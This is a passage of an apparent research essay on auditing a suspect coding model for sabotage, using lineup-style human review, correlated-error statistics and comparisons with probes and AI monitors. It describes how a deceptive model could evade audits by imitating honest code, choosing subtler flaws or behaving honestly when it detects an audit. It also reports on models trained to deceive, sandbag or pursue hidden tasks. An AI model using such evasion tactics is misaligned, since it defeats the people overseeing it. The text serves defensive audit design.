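In the honest sets, reviewers named any given version 6.6% of the time (119 ÷ 6 ÷ 300). If the doubtful model were honest, they should have named its versions about eight times in 120 verdicts, but they named them 15 times (12.5%). Comparing that rate with the rates for honest and planted versions suggests that about 10% of the live versions are sabotaged, but with only 40 live sets, the true share could be from zero to almost a quarter.

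The number of reviewers who named the same version is more informative about that version. The honest sets contain 600 versions that reviewers could have wrongly accused.

| Reviewers who named the version | Planted versions (60) | Versions in honest sets (600) | Ratio of the two rates | Chance of sabotage if the base rate is 1 in 10 | Chance if it is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 50 | 85% | 34% |
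| 2 | 10 | 12 | 8.3 | 48% | 8% |
| 1 | 10 | 77 | 1.3 | 13% | 1% |
| 0 | 10 | 505 | 0.2 | 2% | 0.2% |

Suppose all three reviewers named the model's version in two live sets, two reviewers named it in another two sets, and only one reviewer named it in five others. The company has good reason to investigate the first two versions immediately and the next two soon afterwards. A version that only one reviewer named is hardly more suspicious than it was before the audit. None of these results proves sabotage, but an engineer can test for any flaw a reviewer has described.

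If the reviewers' mistakes were independent, the ratio in the top row would be about 1,000 instead of 50. It is lower because an odd but harmless version can mislead all three reviewers, and a subtle flaw can escape all three. A common formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × φ],

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a φ of 0.391 for nine AI judges, which makes them worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In the company's sets with planted sabotage, φ is 0.5, so the three reviewers are worth 1.5.

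The ratio of 50 is uncertain because it depends on only six honest sets in which all three reviewers agreed on a version. The true ratio could easily be as low as 24 or as high as 130. The ratio also applies to the live sets only if the model's honest code looks no odder than the checked versions, which step 3 tests.

The company should also keep the procedure fixed throughout the audit. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) makes this point about fingerprint examiners, who can be very accurate but lack a standard method, so their measured error rates can't be attributed to any one method. Similarly, if some reviewers ran the code and others only read it, the rates in the table would describe an unknown mixture of the two methods.

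If each version is used only once, this audit needs 1,100 checked versions and another 60 with planted flaws. The company could reuse versions in several sets, each shown to different reviewers, but then a few odd versions could affect many of the results.

### A model that imitates honest work

A model that has learned what honest code looks like may write sabotage that resembles it. A culprit in a lineup has less control over his appearance, since he can shave off his beard but can't choose a face to match the fillers.

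Police once tried to account for changes such as a new beard by warning witnesses that the culprit might look different. Quigley-McBride and Blackall write that this warning made witnesses more willing to choose someone when they were unsure, which increased false identifications without increasing correct ones. The American Psychology-Law Society's 2020 recommendations omit the warning. Telling code reviewers that sabotage may look exactly like honest work could similarly lead them to flag more honest work without catching more sabotage.

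A deceptive model can imitate the style of honest code, but its sabotage still has to do something the specification forbids. The protocol is designed to make all six versions alike in style, so that reviewers have to look for the flaw. A reviewer who clicks every reset link twice will catch a link that works twice, however ordinary the code looks.

This reply is weaker if the model also chooses a subtler flaw. If that lowered d′ from 2 to 1 and the criterion stayed the same, a reviewer would name the sabotaged version about 30% of the time instead of 66%. The sets with planted sabotage would not reveal the drop, because the company's engineers wrote those flaws. The company should therefore treat its measured detection rate as applying only to sabotage no subtler than what it planted. It could ask skilled outsiders or a capable trusted model to write some of the planted flaws, but it still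 would not know how these compared with the doubtful model's best attempt. A strategic model therefore does most to weaken the answer "none" as evidence that there is no sabotage, while an accusation that comes with a demonstrated flaw is as good as before.

A model might also behave honestly whenever it recognised an audit, so auditors should pick the live versions at random from work that the company needs and the model has already done.

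### When the honest versions share the flaw

Reviewers who compare six versions can't notice a flaw that all six contain. Having several trusted models write the honest versions may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two." If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

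rate of shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] × √[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether models make the same errors, using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, in this case to tell whether the model treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, they would both accept the same one 1% of the time if their errors were independent, 3.3% of the time with a correlation of 0.26, and 4.2% with a correlation of 0.36. Mixing families reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% with that probe, and with another kind, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models were judging simple claims rather than writing code, but the results are a reason not to rely on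 a mixture of models. Code written by people, or code that has survived years of use, may be a better source of honest versions.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing which claims are true. They gave each model a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models accept both, they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they both accept the true claim too. The contradictions reveal those six shared errors, but the other four look like agreement on the truth. An organiser could similarly ask reviewers, at different points, whether every reset link expires after one use and whether any link can work twice. This would expose careless answers, but not a mistake that a reviewer makes consistently in both.

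Checking each version against the specification first is still the main defence against a shared flaw. Such a flaw matters less if the company wants to know whether the suspect model is deceptive, because a mistake that five trusted programmers also made is poor evidence of deception. But the website is just as easy to break into, so an audit meant to establish that the code is safe would have failed.

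### Reviewers who come back every day

A witness normally sees one lineup, whereas each reviewer in this audit sees 40 sets and will notice that about a third of them contain sabotage. What she learns can change how much evidence she requires. Take a reviewer who judges one version at a time and considers a miss and a false accusation equally bad. If a share *p* of the versions are sabotaged, she makes the fewest mistakes with a criterion of

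*c* = d′/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] ÷ d′.

With a d′ of 2, the reviewer's best criterion is about 1.4 if 32% of the versions are sabotaged and 3.3 if 1% are. At 3.3, she would catch only about 10% of the sabotage. Real reviewers don't calculate this, but people become stricter when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues note that targets appear in well under 1% of cancer screenings and airport baggage checks. So the audit's error rates would no longer apply if the company removed the planted sabotage and sent the reviewers back to ordinary work.

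The title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* names two other ways to reduce misses. Making audit work more engaging would do no harm, but false feedback would make reviewers distrust the true feedback they need to learn from.

Repeated testing also shows how reliable each judge is, an advantage police don't have. *Individual differences in eyewitness accuracy across multiple lineups of faces* describes an experiment in which 40 people each judged six lineups, half of which included the target. Of these people, 98% were right at least once but only 28% were right all six times, so a single lineup would have made many unreliable people look accurate.

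Forty sets are still too few to rank the company's reviewers. Each reviewer sees about 20 honest sets, so if she accuses a version in 40% of them, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. The company could identify a reviewer who accuses a version almost every time, and it could compare the others by combining several months of results. It should not save effort by showing a reviewer the same set again. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* found that people who saw the same faces in a second lineup were more likely to pick someone but no more accurate at picking the culprit.

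### Should AI monitors do the job instead?

People are the most expensive part of the protocol. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents already meet every goal of code review at least as well as human reviewers, and that companies that still require human approval will create a bottleneck without gaining any real assurance. It is a position paper, but machines have also done better than people in experiments on detecting sabotage.

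Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement the model had reason to know was false. They tested the probes on AI agents, some of which had instructions to complete a hidden task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On SHADE-Arena, the best probes had an AUROC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Xu and colleagues' participants did worse than chance on SHADE-Arena transcripts. However, they gave yes-or-no verdicts on whole transcripts, so their results aren't directly comparable with these scores.

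Probes can also miss deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to recommend a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. When a business customer asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials. When a customer on the free plan asked, it caught only 2%, perhaps because the model didn't represent itself as having the goal in that setting. The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on a model trained to sandbag in mathematics, but rose to 0.93 when the researchers put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation. A company also can't use probes on a model whose activations it can't read.

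A good score doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier findings that even a monitor scoring 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content, and that acting on the warnings of a critic scoring 0.94 can make agents less successful. The rate of false alarms also depends on whether the company counts steps or runs. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of honest steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one alarm in 63% of honest 100-step runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in practice.

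Another approach needs neither activations nor checked versions. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score each answer by how much it helps a separate model, called the expert, to predict the other answers:

score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer).

The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps predict what others will say because it reveals something about the world. The expert can be very weak. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to deceive, then retrained it on scores from an expert about a sixtieth of its size, and the model recovered most of its lost accuracy. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

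This method resembles an all-suspect lineup because it doesn't require anyone to confirm that any of the answers are trustworthy. It can therefore fail if many of the participants deceive. In one test with four participants, the deceptive ones outscored the honest ones when at least half the group was deceptive. A much weaker expert did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The experiments used exam-style questions, so nobody knows how well the method would find sabotaged code.

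The best argument for keeping human reviewers is that they may catch what the monitors miss. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of sabotaged versions and a reviewer misses 34%. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would catch 66% of the monitor's misses. A correlation of only 0.25 between their errors would reduce this to about 14%, by Gorbett and colleagues' formula. On SHADE-Arena, the errors of Xu and colleagues' participants and GPT-5-mini overlapped about as little as if they were independent, but the accuracy of both was close to chance. A better monitor may miss only the flaws that people also find hard to detect.

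The company can measure this by running its monitor on the 60 sets with planted sabotage and counting how many of the monitor's misses the reviewers caught. It should also run the monitor on the 100 honest sets to count its false alarms. If the reviewers caught almost nothing that the monitor missed, the company could keep the checked sets for testing new monitors and stop paying people to review the live ones.
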